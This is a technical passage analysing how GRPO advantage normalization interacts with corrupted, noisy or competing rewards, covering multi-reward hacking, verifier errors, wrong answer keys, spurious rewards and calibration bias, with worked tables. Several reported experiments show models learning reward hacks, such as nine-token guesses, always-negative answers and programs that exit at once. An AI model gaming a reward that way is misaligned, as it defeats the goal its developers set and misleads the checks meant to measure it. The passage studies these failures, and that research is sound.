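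*GDPO* argues that normalizing the sum of several rewards can give different outcomes the same advantages. Take a group of two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, one for correctness and one for format. If the first response satisfies both and the second neither, the sums are 2 and 0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If the first satisfies only the format rule and the second still satisfies neither, the sums are 1 and 0, but the advantages are again +1 and −1. Normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results gives ±2 in the first case and ±1 in the second. The paper reports that its method beats GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and coding, both in correctness and in following rules on format or length.

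In those tasks, both parts measure something the developer wants. If one part is corrupted, separate normalization gives it the same total size as the main part, however small its scores are. The spread group shows this. Treat correctness as the first part and the accidental 0.01 as the second:

| Response | GRPO on the sum | Parts normalized separately, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Four right answers | +1.00 | +0.62 |
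| Wrong answer with the 0.01 bonus | −0.985 | +1.65 |
| Three other wrong answers | −1.005 | −1.38 |

The wrong answer with the bonus loses 1 for being wrong and gains 2.65 for being the only response with it, so it gets the largest advantage in the group. If all four wrong answers received the bonus and none of the right ones did, the two parts would cancel exactly, and the model would learn nothing.

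A small weight on the normalized second part limits the damage. With a weight of 0.1, the wrong answer with the bonus gets −0.735 and the other wrong answers get −1.04. The bonus therefore opens a gap of 0.30 in the spread group, and it would open the same gap in the tied group. With GRPO on the sum, those gaps were 0.02 and 3.02. At this weight, separate normalization makes a small corrupted term about 15 times as strong in the spread group, where the main reward would have diluted it, and a tenth as strong in the tied group, where nothing else differs. Which design is safer depends on how often the main reward is tied.

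Wang tried the weighted version in ALFWorld, normalizing the prediction bonus on its own and limiting its contribution to 0.1. The model did not collapse, but two seeds finished at 27.9% and 32.1% on the final test, against 42.9% and 40.7% without the bonus. Wang attributes the lower scores to separate normalization, which keeps stretching the bonus to a fixed size even as the real differences vanish. That fits the formula, since the contribution of 0.07 in this run was smaller than the 0.1 that did no harm in mean-only GRPO. But the confidence intervals for the first seed and its baseline overlap slightly, so the drop is less certain than the collapse under ordinary GRPO.

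### An easy reward against a hard one

The bonus in ALFWorld was small compared with the main reward. In an October 2026 preprint, *Multi-Reward Hacking* examines what happens when a second reward is easier to earn than the first, starting with equal weights. Its theory uses a model with three behaviours. One earns nothing. One always earns the easy reward, and one pursues the hard reward and succeeds with probability ρ. In addition, a fraction η of responses of the second and third kinds earn both rewards. If a response scores v₁ for earning exactly one reward and v₀ for earning none, the easy behaviour's average advantage over the hard one is

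$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)(v_1 - v_0)$$

This is positive whenever ρ and η are below 1, because the easy behaviour always succeeds. The paper proves that the average GRPO update then moves the model to the easy behaviour from any starting point. The same proof covers mean-only GRPO and the exact policy gradient, so dividing by the standard deviation does not cause this failure. With equal weights, the combined reward is higher for the easy behaviour.

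Giving the easy reward a smaller weight brings the division back into play. With the exact gradient or mean-only GRPO, the model chooses the hard behaviour if the ratio of the easy weight to the hard weight is below ρ. For GRPO the researchers calculated the limit numerically, with groups of eight and no overlap between the two rewards (η = 0). The table shows the largest safe ratio for two starting policies:

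| Success rate ρ of the hard behaviour | Mean-only GRPO | GRPO, starting with 85% hard behaviour | GRPO, starting with 10% hard behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

When the hard behaviour usually succeeds, GRPO tolerates a larger easy reward than mean-only GRPO does. When it usually fails, many groups contain no success on the hard task, and in those groups the easy reward gets full-size advantages at any weight. For ρ of 0.2 or less, even starting from 85% hard behaviour led to the easy behaviour at every ratio down to 0.001. A training set with both easy and very hard prompts may therefore have no weight that is safe for all of them. However, the calculation treats each prompt separately, and a real model that learns to solve easier problems may also start to solve harder ones.

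The researchers then trained Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems with correctness as the main reward. The second reward was for responses shorter than 200 tokens in one setting and for a negative final answer in the other. Rewarding negative answers was a deliberate flaw, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct. The last row shows Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), the paper's proposed defence, which gives the second reward only for correct answers.

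| Training | 1.7B, short answers | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, short answers | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only, GRPO | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights, GRPO | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1, GRPO | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Equal weights, Dr. GRPO | 17.4 | 3.6 | 21.2 | 3.9 |
| Equal weights, MO-GRPO | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
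| TAG, GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

Under most of the combined rewards for short answers, the models ended up writing about nine tokens, just a guess in the required format. When the reward for negative answers had equal weight, practically every answer was negative. A weight of 0.1 was safe for the larger model in one setting and failed in the other three. On the smaller model, weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for negative answers all led to almost only negative answers. Smaller weights only delayed this.

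These results show that MO-GRPO's separate normalization does not protect the main reward, and neither does Dr. GRPO's mean-only advantage when the weights are equal. The main comparison has no mean-only run with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so it doesn't show how removing the division would work when the second reward has a small weight. By the paper's calculation, mean-only GRPO with those weights should be safe on any prompt where ρ exceeds 0.11.

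### Paying the second reward only for correct answers

TAG multiplies the rewards instead of adding them. For a main reward R_P and a second reward R_A, both 0 or 1, the combined reward is

$$R_{\text{TAG}} = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

The experiments used λ = 1, so a wrong answer scored 0 whether or not it was short, a correct long answer scored 0.5 and a correct short answer scored 1. In the theoretical model, this reward reverses the outcome, and training moves to the hard behaviour from any starting point, for every positive λ, as long as ρ is above zero and η is below 1. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the scores are exactly 0, so there are no differences for the division to magnify.

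TAG still used the second reward. The larger model's answers averaged 175 tokens, compared with 310 after training on correctness alone, but the share of problems it solved was about 5 percentage points lower. One programming test gave a second reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The smaller model trained with equal weights learned to write programs that exit at once, and it solved none of the problems. With TAG it solved 33.5%, compared with 32.5% after training on correctness alone.

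TAG protects the main reward from the second one, but it does not correct errors in the second one. When all eight answers in a group are correct, each scores either 0.5 or 1, and GRPO normalizes these scores like those of any other two-valued group. If only one response has the favoured feature, it gets the maximum advantage of 2.65, whatever the value of λ. If the second reward comes from a judge with flawed style preferences, the model will still learn those preferences on the problems it solves reliably. And if the verifier wrongly passes an answer, TAG gives that answer both rewards.

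The method also needs a way to choose which reward to protect. The researchers train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 updates and measure how far its output drifts from the original model's. The reward that causes the least drift becomes the main one, on the reasoning that a shortcut usually requires outputs the original model would almost never produce. Correctness caused the least drift in every test. On the mathematics tasks, the second reward moved the Qwen models 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as correctness did. The researchers acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee a trustworthy reward. A corrupted reward for something the original model already does often could cause little drift, and the method might then protect that reward.

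## Random scoring errors and consistent ones

Normalization can also magnify the errors of a pure pass-or-fail verifier, which sometimes passes a wrong answer. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and the verifier passes each with probability 0.1. A perfect verifier would produce no update for this group. The faulty verifier passes at least one answer in 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% of such groups and exactly one in 38%. When exactly one answer passes, it gets the maximum advantage of 2.65, and the other seven get −0.38.

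The effect on the model depends on which answers pass. If the verifier errs at random, all eight answers are equally likely to pass, so they all have the same average advantage. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so that average must be zero. Each false pass still changes the model, but the changes have no consistent direction. Suppose instead that the verifier passes wrong answers that are round numbers, and that one wrong answer in ten is round. A group still has a 57% chance of containing a false pass, and a single false pass still gets an advantage of 2.65, but every false pass now pushes the model toward round numbers.

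The combined effect of independent random errors grows with the square root of their number. If each error pushes the model equally far, 100 random errors typically move it about 10 times as far as one error does, and 100 consistent errors move it 100 times as far. Random errors therefore add variance to training, while consistent errors add drift. A larger batch reduces only the variance.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and systematic if it also depends on the prompt or the response. The rate of random false passes stays constant during training, but the rate of systematic ones can rise because the model can learn to trigger them.

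One study trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four responses per prompt. Moderate random scoring errors slowed training but hardly changed final accuracy. A rule that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting token had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the token. Under a rule that accepted answers close to the correct one, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Most groups then had equal scores, which gave the models nothing to learn from, and accuracy levelled off below that of clean training. The error rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome would follow.

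### What random flips leave of the signal

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, work out how random errors change the average update. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the verifier passes a wrong answer, and ρ⁻ the probability that it fails a right one. A right answer scores 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one ρ⁺, so the average gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. In mean-only GRPO, the average update on every prompt is multiplied by this same factor. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, it keeps 70% of its size.

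In GRPO the spread changes too. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the verifier passes a share F of its answers, and in very large groups the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is

$$\frac{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}{\sqrt{F(1-F)}}, \qquad F = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,p$$

Without errors this is 1/√(p(1−p)). The table shows the gap for the same two error rates, and adds the exact averages for groups of eight:

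| | p = 0.5, no errors | p = 0.5, with errors | p = 0.02, no errors | p = 0.02, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, very large groups | 2.0 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Mean-only GRPO, very large groups | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

At p = 0.5 the errors hardly change the spread, so GRPO loses the same 30% as mean-only GRPO. At p = 0.02 the clean spread is only 0.14, so dividing by it would magnify the rare successes about sevenfold. False passes raise the spread to 0.32 and outnumber true passes six to one, making up 9.8% of all answers against 1.6%. With these error rates the spread can't fall below 0.3 on any prompt, however hard or easy, so random errors limit the gain from dividing by it. The loss is smaller in groups of eight, where the gain on a clean mixed group never exceeds 3.

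El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training still improves on the reference model as long as 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is positive, but settles at a lower success rate than clean training would. The lower success rate depends on the penalty for drifting from the reference model, because a weaker reward signal balances a constant penalty earlier. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues' theoretical analysis finds that without such a penalty, random errors only slow the model's learning.

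### Correcting for known error rates

If the two error rates are known, the trainer can adjust each observed score r̃ so that its average equals the clean reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. In mean-only GRPO, the shift cancels and only the division by 0.7 remains. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of rates for all prompts, so their correction multiplies every advantage by 1.43, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the drift penalty.

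This helps explain why the correction raised one model's accuracy above what it reached in training without errors. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, random errors at these rates lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 65.7% to 59.8%, and the correction raised it to 71.0%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. A simpler reading is that the original balance between reward and penalty did not suit this model. For Qwen3-0.6B, the correction recovered less than half of the loss, raising accuracy from 69.4% to 71.2%, against 74.3% without errors.

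GRPO cancels the correction entirely, as the paper points out, because the correction is only a shift and a change of scale. The researchers therefore also replace the group spread with an estimate of what it would be without errors. They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B with two existing reward models, whose error rates they estimated from 20% of the training problems:

| Scores used in GRPO | Accuracy with Llama3.1-8B reward model (%) | Accuracy with AceMath reward model (%) |
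|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 76.5 | 72.4 |
| Corrected, normalized as usual | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Corrected, divided by the estimated clean spread | 79.1 | 75.2 |

The paper presents the 72.8% as evidence that correcting the scores without adjusting the spread does harm. But by its own argument, the first two rows have the same advantages, apart from details such as ε. The 3.7-point drop is therefore more likely variation between runs, and it is larger than either gain in the last row.

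### Why lopsided groups are fragile

A verifier that checks only the final answer can also err by passing a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* treats such cases as random errors and examines how much a single error changes a group's advantages.

If the only pass in a group of eight is false, every advantage should have been zero. Instead, the passing response's advantage is off by 2.65 and each of the others by 0.38, for a total error of 5.29. If the group has four passes and one is false, the total error is 3.55. (The paper gives 5.31 and 3.32, which makes the first total 60% larger than the second instead of 49%.) In mean-only GRPO, a single false pass causes a total error of 1.75 in either group, so the extra error in the group with one pass comes entirely from dividing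 by the standard deviation.

The paper's method, S-GRPO, multiplies each group's advantages by a weight chosen to bring them as close as possible, on average, to the advantages that error-free scores would give. If f is the assumed probability of an error in either direction, r̄ the observed pass rate and t the estimated true pass rate, then, leaving out ε,

$$w = (1-2f)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}}, \qquad t = \frac{\bar r - f}{1-2f}$$

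with t cut off at 0 and 1. For a group of eight this gives:

| Passes | f = 0.10 | f = 0.15 | f = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |

S-GRPO's weights make sense if the assumed error rate is right. When a model solves a problem 5% of the time and the verifier errs on 10% of answers, about two thirds of the passes are false. But if the verifier is accurate, the same weights discard useful information. On that problem, 83% of the groups with any pass would have exactly one, and S-GRPO with f = 0.15 would ignore all of them.

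When 10% of individual scores were randomly flipped in a test, GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO. With 20% flipped, GRPO made no visible progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. But 100 steps is too short to tell whether a model has stopped learning or is learning slowly. In theory, GRPO should still learn slowly, because flipping 20% of scores leaves 60% of the average gap between right and wrong answers.

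Without added errors, S-GRPO averaged 56.0% on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 51.5% for GRPO. These are averages over each run's three best checkpoints. The comparison with Dr. GRPO, at 53.5%, is weaker evidence because that number comes from the original Dr. GRPO publication rather than a new run.

### Flipped verdicts and wrong answer keys

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other about how many errors training can tolerate, but the errors they introduced were very different. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports small losses for a model trained to write Python programs. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report substantial losses in mathematics and database queries.

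In the programming experiments, Qwen3 8B wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's score was the share of three unit tests that it passed. The main kind of error inverted every test result for every program in a group with probability f, drawn anew each time the problem came up. A score of r becomes 1 − r for the whole group, so all the advantages change sign. Over many groups the average advantage is

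$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-f)\,A + f\,(-A) = (1-2f)\,A$$

Performance, averaged over two late checks, stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run's 0.890 for error rates up to 20%, and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 50%, where the average signal from the tests is zero, the best score was 0.60, still above the untrained model's 0.49, probably because a penalty for badly formatted answers stayed in place.

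This kind of error cannot magnify anything. If all 16 programs fail every test, inverting the results gives 16 equal scores, and every advantage is still zero. Inverting the scores of individual programs breaks ties, just as false passes do in the group of eight. The runs at an error rate of 10% show a difference in the expected direction. The last two rows replace the unit tests with a language model that predicts whether each test would pass:

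| Errors during training | Seeds | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All results inverted for the whole group, 10% | 6 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test's results inverted for the whole group, 10% | 2 | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| All results inverted for single programs, 10% | 2 | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Single test results inverted, 10% | 2 | 0.854 | 0.852 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
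| 4-billion-parameter judge | 1 | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The researchers point out that all four kinds of inversion have the same average effect on a program's score and differ only after normalization. Two seeds are too few to measure the difference precisely. The smaller judge's result looks more like a consistent error, because the model's real performance peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The researchers caution that the two curves come from different problems and do not show how the model exploited the judge, if it did.

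Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 12,769 problems, after replacing the reference answers with wrong answers that the same model had given. A wrong reference answer stays wrong each time the problem comes up, so the scoring errors are consistent. They also reward mistakes the model already tends to make, and the average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct reference answers.

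When every answer key was wrong, accuracy on three groups of mathematics benchmarks ended 8.5 to 10.0 points below clean training. That was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. The drop grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With half of the keys wrong, none of five modified algorithms consistently outperformed GRPO. One of them, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so that division was probably not the main cause of the drop.

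Human mistakes lowered scores by similar amounts. In a sample of 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, 372 reference queries were corrected. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original sample than when trained on the corrected one.

Gupta and Joshi resolve the conflict by separating two kinds of error, random flips in one paper and wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes in the other. But the papers also count errors differently. A wrong key does not invert the verdicts, because most wrong answers still fail to match it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used the model's majority answer as the key, where only 37% of the keys were right at the start of training but 92% of the rewards were. When half of the groups had inverted verdicts, the programming model's best score fell by 30 points, while Zhu and Kang's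 model, with half of its keys wrong, lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The papers' results conflict less at low error rates than their titles suggest. At an error rate of 10%, Zhu and Kang's model lost 1.5 points from wrong keys. The programming model's best score fell by 0.9 points when whole groups were inverted, 3.6 points when single programs were, and 4.6 points when single test results were.

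Even when verdicts are flipped at random, the results depend on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Lv and colleagues, who used PPO and inverted the rewards for a fixed share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions inverted, against 75.9% with none, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted.

### Training on coin flips

If the verifier passes responses at random, right and wrong answers have the same average advantage, so the average update should be zero and the model should drift in no particular direction. But Gupta and Joshi report that in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

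Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which they say amplifies this model's habit of reasoning in code. When advantages average zero, their effects on a token's probability cancel on average only until clipping takes effect. Suppose that earlier steps on the same batch have raised a token's probability by more than the usual limit of 20%. A positive advantage then no longer raises it, but a negative one still lowers it, so the average effect is downward. A token whose probability was 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, so it never reaches that limit. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, which favours what the model already tends to write.

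Other researchers dispute this explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that attributes the gains to contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. Qwen may have seen the test during pretraining, in which case almost any training could bring out the memorized answers. Another study finds that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and that some other models also improve. The studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

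Zhu and Kang's criticism concerns a different experiment in the same paper. That experiment trained with wrong answer keys and came within 5 points of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang checked the keys and excluded 16.4% of the data because the keys were actually correct. On the remaining problems, the gap widened to 9 points. Their finding does not explain the gains from coin flips, which never used an answer key.

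### When random outcomes still bias the update

In a tied group, random errors cancel on average only if they are equally likely to help each response. If they affect some responses much more than others, dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn them into a consistent bias.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found such a case in training models to predict uncertain events. The model states a probability that an event will happen, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. On average this reward is highest when the stated probability is the true one, so a model that maximizes it should be well calibrated. All responses in a group face the same outcome, but it changes their scores by different amounts, so it is not a shared offset.

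Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and in a group of eight, four responses say 0.70 and four say 0.99:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for saying 0.70 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Score for saying 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |
| Group spread s | 0.17 | 1.70 | |
| Advantage of 0.99, mean-only GRPO | +0.17 | −1.70 | −0.39 |
| Advantage of 0.99, GRPO | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

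The overconfident answer, 0.99, wins by a little most of the time and occasionally loses by a lot. Mean-only GRPO counts the large loss in full and pushes the model away from 0.99. GRPO also divides by the group's spread, which each score contributes to. The large loss raises the spread tenfold, so the division shrinks the loss to the size of the small win. Only the frequency of wins then matters, and because 0.99 wins 70% of the time, training makes the wrong answer more probable.

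Bereket and Leskovec tested four algorithms on simulated events in 20 categories, with a minimal model that only picks a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, with outcomes from real laboratory data and four responses per prompt. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened:

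| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulated events | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68 |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67 |

In the simulation, GRPO ended up stating 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. Accuracy did not reveal this problem because here it only measures whether the stated probability is on the right side of 0.5. Even extremely tight clipping did not change the simulation's results.

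The bias also feeds on itself. Let p be the true probability, σ₁ the average spread of a group's scores when the event happens, and σ₀ the average spread when it does not. For a stated probability p̂ with score r(p̂, 1) or r(p̂, 0), Bereket and Leskovec show that the average advantage is approximately

$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1+\varepsilon}\big(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\big) + \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0+\varepsilon}\big(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\big)$$

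where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores for each outcome. Without the two denominators, this would be the true advantage. When the model's predictions are spread evenly over the whole range, the two spreads are about equal and the bias is small. As the predictions concentrate above 0.5, σ₀ grows larger than σ₁, which reduces the weight of the penalty for being confidently wrong. The model then becomes more confident, and the penalty loses still more weight.

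## When cancelling, dilution or magnification dominates

GRPO may cancel a corrupted reward difference, dilute it until it hardly matters, or magnify it to full size. The outcome follows from a single formula that combines the size of the bonus, the clean reward lost through the target behaviour, the spread of the other scores in the group and the number of responses that show the behaviour.

### A formula for the gap

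The derivation does not come from a published paper, though two special cases do. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* adds the variances of true quality and random error, and Wang proves what happens when a small bonus accounts for nearly all the spread.

Let z_i be 1 if response i shows the target behaviour and 0 if it does not (earlier formulas wrote d_i for this), and let q be the share of the group that shows it. The behaviour earns a bonus of δ and lowers the clean reward by d. The score is then

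$$r_i = c_i + (\delta - d)\,z_i + \xi_i$$

where c_i is the clean reward before the cost d, with a standard deviation of σ within the group, and ξ_i is random error with a standard deviation of τ. If the behaviour is unrelated to c_i and ξ_i, responses that show it score δ − d higher on average than those that do not. A quantity that is 1 for a share q of the group and 0 for the rest has variance q(1−q), and the variances of unrelated terms add up. Dividing the average difference by the group spread gives the advantage gap in favour of the behaviour:

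$$\text{gap} = \frac{\delta - d}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2 + (\delta-d)^2\,q(1-q)}}$$

If the behaviour doesn't reduce the reward in other ways, d is zero and the numerator and the last term contain only δ. In mean-only GRPO the gap is δ − d. The formula assumes that ε is much smaller than the spread; otherwise, ε must be included in the denominator.

In a single group of eight, the behaviour is always at least slightly related to the other differences. The bonus may land on a wrong answer in one group and a right answer in the next. These chance links largely average out over many groups, but a systematic link does not. For instance, if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, a scorer that rewards a confident tone is partly rewarding correctness. The formula can account for this with a negative d.

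Correlations between the other parts of the reward change the standard deviation that normalization divides by. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, write the variance of a summed reward as the sum of all the covariances between its parts. Positively correlated parts therefore increase the standard deviation and lower the gain, while negatively correlated parts do the opposite. Their reward for writing programs gives 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running and 0.60 for passing every test, and a program must pass each check before it can pass the next. If half the programs in a group pass all four checks and half pass none, the sum of these parts has a standard deviation of 0.475. With four independent checks and the same pass rates, it would be 0.33. A formatting term worth 0.05 would create a gap in normalized advantage of 0.11 in the first case and 0.15 in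 the second.

### The regimes

The table applies the formula to a group of eight with a bonus of 0.01.

| | Cost d | Other clean spread σ | Random error τ | Responses with the behaviour | Gap, GRPO | Gap, mean-only GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | any | any | any | 0 or 8 | none | none |
| Dilution | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Dilution, narrower spread | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.01 |
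| Dilution by random error | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Magnification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +3.02 | +0.01 |
| Magnification, even split | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +2.00 | +0.01 |
| Cost exceeds bonus | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Cost exceeds bonus, otherwise tied | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3.02 | −0.02 |

When σ is large, the gap is about (δ − d)/σ. The 0.02 in the second row is twice the raw bonus but small next to the gap of 2 between right and wrong answers in the spread group. When the bonus causes most of the spread, the gap approaches a ceiling of 1/√(q(1−q)), however large or small the bonus is.

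The gap reaches half its ceiling when

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2} = |\delta - d|\,\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$$

This happens when the remaining spread is 0.57 times the net bonus if one response of eight shows the behaviour, and 0.87 times if half of them do. Magnification therefore needs a near-tie, in which the spread from everything else in the group is smaller than the bonus. Pass-or-fail scores in a group of eight are either fully tied or have a spread of at least 0.33, so a bonus of 0.01 in a mixed group opens a gap of no more than about 0.03.

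The gap has the same sign as δ − d, with or without division by the standard deviation. If the behaviour loses more reward than it gains, the update pushes against it, and in an otherwise tied group GRPO does so at full strength. A tie can therefore help the model unlearn a harmful behaviour if the scorer still gives that behaviour a net penalty.

Random error dilutes the bonus just as real differences in quality do, but it also makes the update mostly noise. Zheng and colleagues calculate how often a response whose true quality is one standard deviation above the group average receives a positive advantage. For a group of eight, their formula gives 86% if τ equals σ, 70% if τ is twice σ and 58% if τ is five times σ.

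A corrupted term can also approach the ceiling without a tie if it is large enough. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, and the published training curves show that readability varied more within groups. GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, whose readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90. In one example it wrote English instead of Japanese and earned a readability score of 0.99. A language-model judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

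Dr. GRPO did only somewhat better on that model, with a readability score of 0.77 and a preference rate of 42.6%. The division cannot be the main cause, because it doesn't change the balance between two reward terms within a group. The readability score had the wider range, so it dominated the numerator in both methods.

### Group size

A larger group is more likely to contain a response with a rare target behaviour. It also allows a larger advantage when only one response has it. To combine the two effects, the gap has to be converted into a push on the model. If ū₊ and ū₋ are the average gradient directions of the responses with and without the behaviour, the behaviour's part of a group's update is

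$$q(1-q)\cdot \text{gap}\cdot(\bar u_+ - \bar u_-)$$

In an otherwise tied group with k favoured responses, the factor in front of the bracket is √(k(G−k))/G, which is the size of update that Bay and Yearick derive for pass-or-fail scores. If each response shows the behaviour with a small probability p, a group contains exactly one such response with probability of about Gp. The expected push is then

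$$Gp\cdot\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G} = p\,\sqrt{G-1}$$

In mean-only GRPO the push is δp(1−p)(G−1)/G, or roughly δp at common group sizes. The approximation for GRPO holds only while Gp is well below 1. In very large groups, GRPO's push levels off at √(p(1−p)).

The next table gives exact values for p = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. Its last two columns add the share of groups that tie on the main reward, using Bay and Yearick's estimates on the Big-Math problems as an example.

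| Group size | Chance of a mixed group | Push in a tied group, GRPO | Push, mean-only GRPO | Groups tied on Big-Math | GRPO push × tied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.026 | 0.000087 | 44% | 0.011 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.037 | 0.000093 | 32% | 0.012 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.067 | 0.000097 | 17% | 0.011 |

Going from 8 to 64 responses makes the push in tied groups 2.6 times as large but also makes ties 2.6 times as rare, so the two effects cancel almost exactly on this dataset. This is a coincidence, and it depends on the assumption that the behaviour is equally common on easy, medium and hard problems.

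How quickly ties disappear as groups grow depends on the task. Big-Math has many problems of medium difficulty, for which a larger group usually contains both right and wrong answers. But 11.2% of its problems are always or never solved, so they tie at any group size. Ties hardly disappear at all in ALFWorld. *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that, of 100 tasks, 39 had attempts that all failed or all succeeded with groups of 8, and 38 did with groups of 16. Doubling the group size there would leave the number of ties almost unchanged and raise the total push on a rare behaviour by about 40%.

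*Prism-GRPO* (2026), a method for training robot-control models, uses a quality term to break ties between attempts with the same outcome. With 512 attempts per update, it outperformed ordinary pass-or-fail training most with groups of 8, less with 16 and hardly at all with 32, because larger groups had fewer ties to break. A corrupted term would lose influence in the same way if ties became rarer as quickly when groups grew.

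The expected push is an average, and a rare behaviour may not follow it in any particular run. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which the usual tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. They varied how often the pretraining games showed the switch, then trained the models with mean-only GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested and 53 learned to switch for all nine.

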